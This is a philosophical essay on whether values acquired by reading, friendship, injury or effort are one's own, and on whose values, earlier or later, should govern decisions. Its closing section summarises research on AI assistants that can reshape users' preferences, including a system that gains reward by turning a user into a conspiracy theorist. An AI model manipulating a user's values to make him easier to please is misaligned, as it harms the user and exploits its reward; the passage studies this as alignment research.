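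The narrow reading treats the first two Neds alike. Books and friends in the choir are both normal causes of a change in values, so Ned's character is continuous whichever one made him a pacifist. The injury breaks that continuity, though much else still links him to the recruit he was at twenty, such as his memories and his love for his sister.

Parfit didn't say what counts as a reliable cause of a change in character. Ordinary thought and experience presumably do. A stray splinter doesn't, because splinters in the heads of a hundred soldiers would change their characters in different ways. But a surgeon who could reliably turn people into pacifists would count, which makes the wide reading a strange test of whether a value is one's own. If such a surgeon secretly made Ned a pacifist, Ned's pacifism would seem less his own, or at least no more his own, than if a splinter had caused it.

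On the widest reading, all three Neds pass. Parfit defended this reading by imagining a treatment that usually does nothing but occasionally cures a disease completely. The patients it cures are as healthy as if it always worked, so he thought the unreliability of the cause didn't matter. This is a good argument about survival, which was his subject, but it is less convincing about convictions. If one juror votes guilty after hearing the evidence and another after tossing a coin, only the first has reached a verdict. Similarly, if Ned's arguments had nothing to do with his becoming a pacifist, we learn something about his pacifism, whereas a patient's health is the same whatever cured him.

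Even on the narrow reading, we can't tell whether Ned's friends were a choir or a cult. A cult also changes people through experience, and its recruits respond to that experience in natural ways, so the change has a normal cause in either case.

### Wanting to want it

Harry Frankfurt thought the cause of a changed value didn't matter at all to whether it was one's own. In a 1971 essay, he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about desires. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) gives the example of Sharon, who enjoys smoking medical marijuana but thinks she would be a better mother without it. She wants to smoke, and she also wants not to want to. If she wants her first-order desire not to smoke to be the one that moves her to act, she has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He thought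 only creatures with such volitions were persons. He called those who don't care which of their desires moves them to act, such as small children, "wantons".

In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) described the desires people find in themselves as raw material, which they can accept or reject. Suppose a father who adores his son is suddenly struck by a desire to kill him. The father doesn't really want to kill his son, and Frankfurt denied that the desire gives him even a weak reason to do so. By contrast, a person makes a desire his own when he accepts it, even if only with "weary resignation." Frankfurt disagreed with Aristotle's view that people are partly responsible for their characters because their own choices helped to form them. For Frankfurt, what counts is what a person does now with the attitudes he has, "and not the story of how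 we came to be" in that position. He added that blind chance might produce the harmony between a person's desires and his attitudes to them.

So at forty Ned owns his pacifism in all three versions. The injury looks more troubling if we follow it year by year. Suppose that at thirty Ned still wants to be a good soldier, but vomits at the rifle range. For Frankfurt, his disgust is then something that happens to him, like a tic or a spasm. By thirty-five the scar has spread and changed his attitude to the disgust, and he is now glad of it. On this view the disgust has become his own, though only more scarring has happened in between. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, objects that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice expresses the person, because indoctrination can produce those desires too. In Ned's case, a splinter evidently produced them.

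The philosopher Gary Watson raised a related difficulty in 1975. Sharon's second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should settle what she really wants. If she needs a third-order desire to back it up, she will need a fourth-order one to back up the third, and so on without end. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively, but Watson replied that stopping there was arbitrary.

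Frankfurt compared a person evaluating her desires to someone doing arithmetic. Someone who has added up a column of figures could always check the total again, but stopping isn't arbitrary if he has no doubts about it and expects the same answer next time. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating her desires when she finds no conflict among them and expects none. Frankfurt called this wholeheartedness, and in 1992 he explained it as satisfaction, meaning that a person has no tendency to change her state of mind.

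The comparison with arithmetic explains why it is reasonable to stop checking, but it doesn't show that the total is right. A man who consistently misreads a 7 as a 1 will get the same wrong answer every time. The injured Ned can re-examine his pacifism as often as he likes and find no conflict, but he uses the same damaged brain each time.

Peeters finds satisfaction too weak to make someone a person, and thinks it is hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. Wholeheartedness can also be too strong a requirement. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue from cases in which being torn is good for a person. The Ned who reads is probably torn for years between loyalty to his comrades and his growing doubts. If a value is fully his only when he is wholehearted about it, then neither the loyalty nor the doubts are fully his at thirty, when he is thinking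 hardest about them. That would be odd, because taking his values seriously would make them less his own.

### Accepting how the value arose

John Christman, who began from Frankfurt's idea, added a person's history to it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. Put in terms of Ned's pacifism, they are:

1. He didn't resist its development when he paid attention to how it was developing, or wouldn't have resisted if he had paid attention.
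2. His lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. His reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The Ned who reads passes Christman's test easily, because he watched himself change his mind and could have put the books down. The Ned with Quaker friends has to imagine someone telling him at thirty, "You hate killing because you eat with people who hate it." He might well be untroubled and ask how else anybody learns what is worth hating. But if his friends had kept him away from his old comrades and sulked whenever he raised a doubt, he would fail the second condition. Christman's test can therefore distinguish ordinary social influence from manipulation, which the narrow reading of Parfit's phrase couldn't.

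The injured Ned would probably fail Christman's test. If a doctor had shown him the scan at twenty-three and explained that scar tissue was about to make him a pacifist, he would have asked for an operation. The conditions concern whether he would have resisted while the change was under way, so it doesn't matter that at forty he might call the splinter the best thing that ever happened to him. But the change took eighteen years. By thirty-five he was mostly a pacifist, and perhaps he would have welcomed that year's small advance of the scar. Christman's test therefore excludes the injury only if we put the question to Ned early enough.

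The test also covers only how a value began. Mele pointed out that the rationality in the third condition applies to the person's reflection on how the desire developed, and Christman told Mele that he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. Without that requirement, a conviction that began in careful thought could become a compulsion and still count as the person's own.

Mele gave the standard case for thinking that a value's history affects whether it is one's own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagined two philosophy professors. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to care about philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is as gifted but cares more about other things, so their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values and remove those that would compete with them. Beth wakes up as devoted to philosophy as Ann and, on reflection, fully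 endorses this devotion. Mele thought that Ann's devotion was her own and that Beth's wasn't. If he is right, present attitudes alone can't determine whether a value is one's own, because Ann's and Beth's match.

According to Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, writers on autonomy commonly hold that a desire must have the right sort of history, which they usually take to mean proper origins. It is harder to say which origins are improper. On Hyun's account, authentic values have a history free of coercion and manipulation, among other things, which disqualifies Beth's devotion. But nobody manipulated Ned, whose injury was caused by a splinter. If his injury undermines ownership as much as Beth's brainwashing does, the problem can't lie only in what other people did. In both cases the change bypassed the person's ability to consider what was happening. By contrast, when Ned's friends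 influenced him without argument, he could see how they lived and ask himself whether he wanted to live that way.

Christman later stopped requiring that a person identify with a value. He asked instead whether she would feel alienated from it, and want to repudiate it, if she reflected on it in light of how she came to have it. Quante criticizes this change in *Autonomous by Default* (2013). The new test is easier to satisfy, because people have many values that they have never endorsed and wouldn't repudiate. Even the injured Ned might pass it, if he learns about the scar at forty and isn't troubled. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman raises another problem, that making self-reflection central seems to demand more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Hardly anyone could say accurately why they hold their deepest convictions, and Ned couldn't have done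 so without a brain scan.

### A story he can truthfully tell

In *The Constitution of Selves*, Schechtman answered her characterization question by arguing that people make themselves who they are when they understand their lives as unfolding stories. They rarely tell these stories aloud, and the stories mostly show in what they expect, regret and find natural to do next. Traits and experiences belong to a person to the degree that they fit into the story. Schechtman also required that the person be able to explain parts of the story when someone reasonably asks, and that the story broadly agree with the facts, so a man who sincerely tells the story of his victory at Austerlitz doesn't thereby become Napoleon.

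The first Ned's story is about books and the second's is about people, and a listener can follow either. The injured Ned also has a coherent story, in which he grew up and saw that killing was wrong, but it gets the cause wrong and so fails the second constraint. When he finds out about the scar, he has to revise it, and an identity crisis may follow. In such a crisis, Velleman (2020) writes in *Self to Self*, a person's self-image, his sense of who and what sort of person he is, starts to fall apart, and he says that he no longer knows who he is. The scan threatens Ned's image of himself as someone who outgrew violence.

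A man who becomes a pacifist because of a brain injury may be able to repair the break in his life story. Life stories often include accidents, and he can say, "I got a piece of metal in my head, it made me hate killing, and then I had to decide what to do about that." On Schechtman's view, the pacifism would be less fully his at first, because nothing he cared about led up to it, but it could become more so as he connected it to the rest of his life. Velleman also thinks a self-image is partly self-fulfilling, since thinking of yourself as shy, or as interested in jazz, can help make it true. A man who sees himself as a pacifist will probably read pacifist books and make pacifist friends.

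This is also the weakness of the narrative view. People are good at telling stories that make sense of whatever happened to them, and someone who tells the story at forty already has the values it has to explain. Requiring the story to be accurate rules out false causes, but it still leaves people a lot of room to choose the true causes that flatter them.

### Acting as one person

Korsgaard replied to Parfit that a person has to regard herself as one agent in order to plan and act, whatever the correct metaphysics of persons. She considered whether a succession of agents in one body might cooperate by a kind of contract but, as Anomaly explains, saw that the comparison was strained. A later agent could carry out an earlier one's plans, but would have no reason to if those plans went against its own interests. The pacifist Ned has no contractual obligation to the recruit. If anything unites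 them, it has to be that each acts as someone with a past and a future.

Christine Korsgaard defines a practical identity as "a description under which you value yourself", such as parent, teacher or soldier. As Justin White explains her account in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), people can step back from their impulses, so they have to decide which to act on. They endorse the impulses that fit their practical identities and reject those that don't. When someone acts on an impulse that fits, they can regard what they do as their own action and not as some force at work in them.

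On this view, Ned makes pacifism his own when he starts to value himself as a pacifist and acts accordingly, by resigning or refusing to train recruits. Korsgaard allows that people adopt many identities for only minimal reasons, so it doesn't matter that he joined the choir for the singing. The injured Ned's disgust is a force at work in him while he still values himself as a soldier, but not once he resigns because of it. Like Frankfurt, Korsgaard counts a change as the person's own once they have taken it up, whatever caused it.

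White thinks practical identities include more than what people think of themselves. He describes Samantha, who apologizes too readily and resolves to stop. She now values herself as someone who stands her ground, but tense situations still seem to call for an apology, and she backslides. He therefore separates how a person thinks of herself from how the world appears to her, which can lag behind. The Ned who reads is in Samantha's position. At thirty he calls himself a pacifist, but his heart still lifts when a regiment marches past. The other two Neds still call themselves soldiers at thirty, but soldiering already looks ugly to them, and they revise their opinion of themselves only later. If owning a changed value depends on leading the change instead of finding out about it afterwards, the Ned who reads has the best claim to his pacifism. But this standard would also cast doubt on most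 of what people learn from those they love.

### Working towards a value one can't yet see

None of this explains how someone could deliberately acquire a value he doesn't understand. Galen Strawson posed the problem as a dilemma about self-creation. If a person's old values give him good reason to adopt a new one, in adopting it he is only applying values he already had. If they don't, he has no reason of his own to adopt it, and the change just happens to him. Either way, it seems, nobody can give himself truly new values.

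Agnes Callard argued in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often try to acquire values they don't yet hold. A student might take a class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, although it mostly bores her now. She can't yet hear what makes it worth loving, so she acts partly on reasons she already understands, such as wanting to please the teacher or to be cultured. But she knows that these are poor substitutes for a music lover's reason, and she expects to outgrow them. Callard called such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a better reason the person hopes to have.

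Unlike Gandhi or Armstrong, the student treats her present grasp of music's value as defective and takes her standard from the music lover she hopes to become, rather than requiring her later values to satisfy her present ones. If she succeeds, she will be able to say what she was trying to hear all along. This is how Callard escapes Strawson's dilemma. The new value doesn't follow from the student's old ones, but it doesn't merely happen to her either, because she was working towards it.

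Suppose Ned borrows Tolstoy because the chaplain seems to understand something about the dead that he doesn't. At first he reads mainly to hold his own in their arguments, and he half knows that this isn't why the book matters. If he becomes a pacifist after twenty years of this, he has the strongest claim to a value that his younger self couldn't have approved with understanding. As a recruit, Ned couldn't approve of pacifism because he didn't see what there was to approve of, but he could try to see it, do the work, and let what he found correct him. Someone who merely approves of a procedure, such as "listen to good arguments", has a weaker claim, because the procedure may lead him somewhere he never wanted to go. Nobody could have given Ned those twenty years of effort overnight, the way Beth's dean gave her Ann's values.

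The Ned in the choir is an aspirant only if he keeps going back because he suspects that the Quakers see something he is missing. He isn't one if he goes for the singing, but it would be harsh to conclude that his pacifism isn't his own. Most people never aspired to learn their first language or to love their parents. So aspiration seems to be enough for ownership but not necessary. If so, the injured Ned's lack of aspiration wouldn't by itself show that his changed values aren't his own.

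The table sets these verdicts side by side. For Parfit's three readings, "yes" means only that Ned's character stays continuous through the change.

| Account | Ned reads | Ned makes friends | Ned is injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit, normal cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parfit, any reliable cause | Yes | Yes | No, though a skilled surgeon would qualify |
| Parfit, any cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frankfurt | Yes | Yes | Yes, once he accepts it |
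| Christman's 1991 test | Yes | Yes, unless his friends stifled his doubts | Probably not |
| Schechtman | Yes | Yes | Less fully, and only if he knows the true story |
| Korsgaard | Yes | Yes | Yes, once he acts on it as his own |
| Callard | Yes, if he was reaching for something | Only if he was | No |

### Corruption that feels like growth

Victor, another invented recruit, is a gentle young man whom the army posts to an interrogation unit. The first session makes him ill. An older colleague he admires tells him he will understand in time. Victor suspects that the man sees something he can't, and sets out to learn it. He makes himself stay in the room and treats his squeamishness as a beginner's failing. He knows that, for now, he mainly wants the older man's respect. After ten years, he sees a prisoner's terror only as information and thinks his younger self was childish.

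Victor's ten years feel to him just as the music student's feel to the student. He too had an inkling, a teacher, and reasons he expected to outgrow, and he later says that he finally understands. His sense of having grown is therefore not evidence that he has.

The way their values changed does not clearly separate Victor from the student. People who watch suffering every day often go numb, so Victor would probably have lost his horror whether or not there was anything in the work to understand. But people also come to like music simply by hearing it often, so the student's new taste may have a similar cause. Perhaps she has learned to notice more, since she can now tell a good performance of a quartet from a dull one. But an experienced interrogator also reads fear better than a beginner does. Victor has lost the feeling that fear is a reason to stop, and anyone who counts that as a loss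 of understanding is relying on a view about cruelty that he no longer shares.

A defender of Callard could say that Victor only thought he was aspiring. On her account, aspiring means coming to grasp a value, and nobody can grasp a value that isn't there. This reply rules out aspiring to bad values, but it also makes whether Ned was aspiring depend on whether pacifism is right. A general and a Quaker who knew every fact about his twenty years would have to disagree about whether he had aspired at all. If aspiration is what makes his conviction his own, they would also have to disagree about whether it was his own. It seems better to say that a person can come to hold a bad value through work, as well as a good one, and that the work makes either of them his own.

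### Mine and wrong

If Victor's cruelty weren't his own, it would be hard to see why we should blame him for it. We would treat him like someone with a brain tumour, who needs a doctor. Because he spent ten years making himself cruel, we can hold the cruelty against him. More generally, Frankfurt held that the inner unity he described is purely structural, so it doesn't depend on what a person wants. Christman and Gerald Dworkin likewise allow that an autonomous person might be a tyrant or choose to be a slave.

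You can object to one of your own values by disowning it, as Frankfurt's father disowns the impulse to kill his son, or by thinking it bad. The father does both, which makes the two objections easy to confuse, and experiments on the "true self" suggest that people often do confuse them. But either objection can apply without the other. If pacifism is right, the injured Ned at thirty, who vomits at the range and longs to be a proper soldier, has a good response to killing that isn't his own, while Victor at thirty has a bad response that is his own.

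If, as Korsgaard holds, an action is fully mine only when it fits the descriptions under which I value myself, bad actions that don't fit them are in danger of not counting as mine. McDonald argues along these lines that her account leaves too little room for responsibility for wrong or irrational acts, and suggests that Kantians look to Frankfurt's instead. Victor's actions count as his on Korsgaard's view, since he values himself as an interrogator. A harder case is a colleague who thinks of himself as a kind man, hurts prisoners every day and says each evening that this isn't who he really is. White points out that people say this both when they are trying to change and when they are in denial. To disown his cruelty, the colleague has to fight it, not just leave it out of his description of himself. Frankfurt required a person to renounce the inclination and struggle "conscientiously"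 to stop it affecting what he does.

A person can come to own a value after acquiring it. When the doctors show Ned the scan at forty, he can't simply trust his own reflection, because the scar may be shaping that too. But he can read what uninjured pacifists have written, see whether any of them reached the same conviction, and test his arguments on people who disagree. If he does this and keeps the conviction, even someone who thinks a value's history matters could agree that he has begun to make it his own, because its history now includes this scrutiny as well as the injury.

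Neither a splinter nor a dean changed Agnes's values. At seventy she accepts them without inner conflict, and she could accurately explain how she came to hold most of them. Her opinion of landlords is the doubtful one. If someone had told her at fifty that she thought better of them because she was about to become one, she might have been angry, and under Christman's third condition her anger would be worth investigating. The rest of her later values look like her own on nearly every account, so the young woman who finds them contemptible has to argue that they are wrong rather than that they belong to somebody else.

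## Whether earlier or later values should decide

Suppose that the values Agnes holds at seventy are entirely her own. At twenty, she still needs a reason to let them decide anything, since her brother's values are his own too and she doesn't consult them before giving away half her wages. But her older self, unlike her brother, will have to live on whatever money is left. Both the younger and the older Agnes have some claim to decide what happens to the money, and they want to use it in opposite ways. Parfit describes a man who foresees a conflict of this kind and tries to ensure in advance that his present values prevail.

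### A promise the husband can't undo

A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. His ideals are essential to him, he says, and if he loses them, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

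Most people think that someone who receives a promise can, if he is in his right mind, release the person who made it. Parfit contrasts the Russian husband with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can later refuse him because addiction clouds his judgement, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit suggests, she must believe that in some sense she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married. On this view, the man now asking is only that young man's later self. He cannot release her, just as no one could release you from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

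The main objection is that this reading undermines the young man's right to the land, which he hasn't yet inherited when he signs. If the man who will inherit it is somebody else, the young man is giving away another man's property, and if they are the same man, he can change his mind later. Parfit could reply that the connection between them is a matter of degree, but then the young man's right to give away the estates weakens along with the older man's right to release his wife.

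Parfit suggests that someone who has changed a great deal since making a promise may no longer be bound by it, which would explain why some people think only short-term promises carry moral weight. So if the wife has changed as much as her husband has, the reasoning that stops him from releasing her from her promise may also mean that she is no longer bound by it. The case works only if she has stayed much the same while he changed.

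Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, gives another reason not to divide the husband in two. "You are not a different person just because you are very different," she writes, provided you brought the changes about yourself. Parfit compared a person to a nation with its historical periods, but Korsgaard prefers to compare a person to a state, which exists because its citizens have adopted a way of settling conflicts and planning together. A state can reverse its policy by its own procedures and remain the same state. On this view, the husband can speak for the man his wife married if he reasoned his way out of socialism. His claim is weaker if he just gradually lost his socialism over years of dinners with other landowners. Bělohrad (2014) defends Parfit's approach against her in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, arguing that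 concerns such as self-concern do need a metaphysical theory to justify them.

Our sympathy for the wife in Parfit's example probably comes partly from agreeing with the young man about the land, and not only from ideas about selves. Suppose instead that a young landowner fears that reading will turn him into a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the estates away. Twenty years later, after much reading, he begs her to let the peasants have the land. The promise is as serious and the change in him as great as in Parfit's example, but few people would admire her for refusing.

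### Giving every self a vote

Someone who doesn't know whether her earlier or later values are right could try to give weight to both. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to this idea through his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he had struggled with for over a decade. He valued time with his friends and knew he would lose some of it, but he had also watched friends become parents and start to care more about time with the child. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) asks whose values should count in decisions like this. One of its cases closely resembles the Russian's. Fernando's pension scheme offers to send 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He likes the idea now, but he knows that by then he will want the money to go to his children.

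According to the standard theory of rational choice, you should decide whether to take an umbrella by considering how likely it is to rain and how much you would mind getting wet. Someone whose values will change has two answers to questions of the second kind, one for now and one for later. Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. He doesn't think changing beliefs raise the same difficulty as changing values. If someone deciding for a group uses her own beliefs, after taking account of what the others know, nobody can complain, because they all wanted to get the facts right. But they could complain if she used only her own values.

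His rule is a weighted average. Each self scores each option, and the person deciding gives each self a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of the self who gave it. With three selves, the total is *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃, where the *w*s are weights and the *u*s are scores. If she doesn't know how things will turn out, she calculates this total for each possibility and averages the totals by probability.

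Suppose Agnes, at twenty, can sign a binding pledge to give away half her income after she turns sixty.

| | Sign the pledge | Don't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Score from Agnes at 20 | 9 | 1 |
| Score from Agnes at 45 | 4 | 6 |
| Score from Agnes at 70 | 1 | 8 |
| Total with equal weights | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Total with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Total with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

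Everyone's scores stay the same across the last three rows, but the choice changes twice, so much depends on how we set the weights. If Agnes at forty-five always has a third of the weight, the pledge wins once the young woman's weight exceeds about 0.36.

The second set of weights is based on connectedness, counting only values. Agnes still has fifty of her hundred original values at forty-five and none at seventy. The weights are therefore in the ratio 100 to 50 to 0, or two-thirds, one-third and zero, so Agnes at seventy has no say. If we also counted memories and intentions, she would get some weight, but the pledge would still win by 6.7 to 3.2 if she got a tenth and Agnes at forty-five got three-tenths. Parfit reasoned similarly when he suggested that a much-changed convict might deserve less punishment.

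But the pledge takes effect only after sixty, so the woman with the least weight is the one who will have to live with it. Pettigrew gives a different reason for counting later selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post for Open for Debate that summarizes his view, he argues that we owe our future selves something because our decisions affect them. Someone might choose the third set of weights for that reason. He adds that we may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for us. If so, Agnes at seventy may owe something to the woman of forty-one who bought the house, but not much to the woman of twenty, whose sacrifices were all for strangers. Pettigrew says that these duties leave "a lot of wiggle room", and in Agnes's case they allow either answer.

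Weighting by connectedness also makes people change their minds in a predictable way. At seventy, Agnes would give two-thirds of the weight to her current self, one-third to the woman of forty-five and none to the young woman. The pledge would then score 2.0 and escaping it 7.3. So she would pay a lawyer at twenty to draw up the pledge and another at seventy to get her out of it. Arif Ahmed has raised a similar objection to discounting the future by connectedness. Pettigrew answers that being open to exploitation doesn't make someone irrational.

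Another problem is that the scores have no fixed scale. Doubling all of young Agnes's scores doesn't change what she prefers, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. But if we double them in the table and keep the weights equal, the pledge wins by 7.7 to 5.3. Pettigrew therefore needs a way to put the preferences of a woman of twenty and a woman of seventy on one scale, and he spends a chapter comparing proposals. He also accepts that his rule can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes, so he proposes describing them in enough detail that no past, present or possible future self would care about anything left out.

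### Whether the present self has to listen

Brian Hedden would say that Agnes doesn't need the weights. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argued that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your current state of mind, and that your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. One of his reasons comes from puzzles about identity. It seems strange that, if Parfit had a rational duty to be loyal to his later self, he would have to work out whether he was Lefty, Righty or neither before he knew what he ought to do.

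On this view, it can be rational for the young Russian to sign the document and for the middle-aged one to try to revoke it. Agnes can also be rational at both ages when she pays her two lawyers, just as two people who want opposite things can both be rational and still lose money to the same middleman.

Hedden's view need not make people treat their old age absurdly. Pettigrew's example is Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now and will probably hate it at ninety. He can turn it down without a rule about later selves, because he wants to ride rollercoasters only for as long as he enjoys them. Philosophers call such a want conditional on its own persistence. Fernando's wish to give to charity isn't conditional in this way, and neither is Agnes's at twenty. She wants strangers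 to have enough to eat whether or not she will care about it in fifty years. People often talk of deferring to a later self when they mean only that they don't want to waste money now on something they won't enjoy later.

Hedden can also point out that if later values count because they are mine, earlier ones should count for the same reason. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost the wish and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Hardly anyone would tell her to join the band for the sake of her younger self. Pettigrew is more willing than most to give past selves some weight, but he bases this on gratitude, not on identity alone.

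Korsgaard would reply, as she did to Parfit, that anyone with plans has to identify with the self who will carry them out. Even if that is true, it gives young Agnes a reason to expect her later self to cooperate, not a reason to obey her. So Hedden seems to be right that being the same person doesn't by itself give later values authority. But his view doesn't settle how much Agnes should care about her seventy-year-old self, which was part of her question.

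### Choices nobody can score in advance

Hedden and Pettigrew both assume that a person can put some value on her options. L. A. Paul doubted this about some of the most important choices in life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagined that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say that it's wonderful and that you can't understand it until you try. Paul pointed out that an experience can transform you by teaching you what something is like when you couldn't have learned this any other way, and by changing what you care about. Becoming a parent may do both. You can't judge the new life by your present values, because you can't yet imagine it, and you don't yet have the values you would judge it by afterwards.

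Pettigrew replies that we can treat this as uncertainty. Agnes doesn't know how she will score the pledge at seventy, but she can list the possible scores and estimate how likely each one is. Suppose she thinks she has a one in ten chance of still holding her old convictions at seventy, and so of scoring the options as she does now. With equal weights, the pledge then wins by 4.9 to 4.8, although it lost when her convictions were certain to change.

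To estimate those chances, Agnes would have to look at how other people turned out. Paul objects that someone who decides to have a child based on surveys has left herself out of the decision. Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become. This is a reasonable way to choose a life for the experiences it would bring. But it's less helpful for the pledge, because Agnes wants to sign it for what it will do for strangers, and she can learn that without becoming someone new.

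Choosing whatever you will be glad about afterwards, without scoring the options, doesn't work when you would regret either choice. In an example from Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), you know that if you marry you will prefer to be single, and that if you stay single you will prefer to be married. Bykvist argued that some obvious theories of prudence, which concerns what is good for you, break down here, and he tried to build a better one. If strengths of preference are comparable, they may help. Suppose that as a married person you would score marriage 6 and single life 8, and as a single person you would score single life 3 and marriage 7. You would be sorry either way, but if you married you would be living a life you scored at 6 instead of one you scored at 3.

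In the second case, your later self approves whatever you do. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk, but she will have a different child. If she conceives now, she will love that child and wouldn't swap it for any other, so she will be glad she didn't wait. That future gladness is still a terrible reason not to wait. Her later love isn't the result of brainwashing, and there is nothing wrong with it, but she can't use it to make the choice because the child she would love will exist only if she conceives now.

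### An adviser who has seen everything

People who distrust both their present and their later values might turn to an adviser who knows more than they do now or will later. On a full information account of well-being, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew all the relevant facts and what each possible life would be like. Mill similarly thought that people who know two options well are the ones to ask which is better. In the 1990s, David Sobel and Connie Rosati gave reasons to doubt that a fully informed adviser could speak for you.

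Sobel (1994) questioned whether one mind could know every life from the inside. Living an Amish life partly involves not knowing much about the alternatives, so someone who had tried a hundred other lives couldn't experience it as the Amish do. If she forgot the others to do so, she could no longer compare them. Rosati (1995) thought that even an adviser who managed to know every life might have no authority over you. To appreciate some lives you would need traits and feelings you don't have, and by the time you acquired enough of them you might be a very different person. Her preferences would show what suits her, but you could fairly ask why they should matter to you. The galaxy-sized Joe is an extreme case, but a well-informed human being could also be different enough from you to raise the same doubt. To know from the inside what it is like to be Agnes at seventy, Agnes at twenty would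 need to have loved a daughter for thirty-seven years, and that love is one of the things that changed her mind.

The philosopher Peter Railton had proposed that the adviser should say what she would want if she were in your place, not what she wants for herself. Under this proposal, a wine expert wouldn't recommend wines that a beginner can't enjoy. But it doesn't answer Rosati's objection, because a woman who now despises charity might give the girl poor advice even if she keeps the girl's situation in mind.

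A better reply comes from Sobel himself, who later defended idealized desires against David Enoch. Enoch had compared improving someone's desires to putting fresh batteries in a watch, which we do because there is a correct time that the watch doesn't create. He argued that if we have to correct people's desires before trusting them, there must likewise be truths about value that don't depend on desires. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers that idealization gives people information so that they know what they would really be choosing. He imagines a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which she cleanses her palate between flavours. The testers needn't believe that there is a correct flavour. They only want her to respond to how each one really tastes. In another example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that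 they are incompatible, so the marriage she wants isn't the one she would get.

If that is why information matters, we need an adviser more like Carlsmith's ghost than one who knows everything. The ghost can correct our picture of the options and has otherwise changed as little as possible. This answers much of Rosati's worry, and it lets young Agnes accept some of what the old woman tells her and question the rest. Agnes should believe her about how tiring it is to give away half one's wages and what it is like to own a house. But when the old woman says that large gifts mostly flatter the giver, she may be reporting something she noticed, or she may just care less about the people who receive them. Young Agnes is entitled to ask which, though the answer won't always be clear.

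### When the adviser can change the person

The designers of an AI assistant face a harder version of the problem than in the cases so far, because the assistant may influence what its user later values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for junk food. She later tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Like the Russian's wife, the assistant must choose between an earlier request and a later one that contradicts it.

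Researchers usually model such choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action that affects which state comes next, and a reward function scores the step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else in her mind that affects how she would score things. The system's actions can also change her cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

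In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now scores this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If designers score each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, the system loses 100 and then gains 100 twice over three steps, so its best policy is to convert him. If they use his initial preferences instead, the system leaves him alone. But under that same rule, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later recovers by chance, the system will turn him back into one.

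A person's initial preferences can also favor a choice that will replace those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him at it even after he comes to hate it, because the young Derek would have wanted that.

They compare eight ways to choose whose preferences count:

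| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The ones she has at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The ones she has at the end | The system can change her in any way that leaves her satisfied |
| The ones she has at the start | She may be stuck with them, or be miserable once they are satisfied |
| The ones she would have had at each moment without the system | The system can't help her improve on them, and may still influence her |
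| The ones she has at each moment, with a ban on influencing her | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| The ones she has at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set that the designers treat as correct | The designers have to decide which set that is |
| All the ones she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only policy that none of them counts as worse than doing nothing |

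Several of these are familiar from Agnes's life. The second amounts to doing whatever you will be glad you did. The seventh includes Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The last is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone only if every self that person could become would regard the result as at least as good as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system could only leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation, and suggest that if a system can't do any unambiguous good in some setting, its designers should ask whether to build it.

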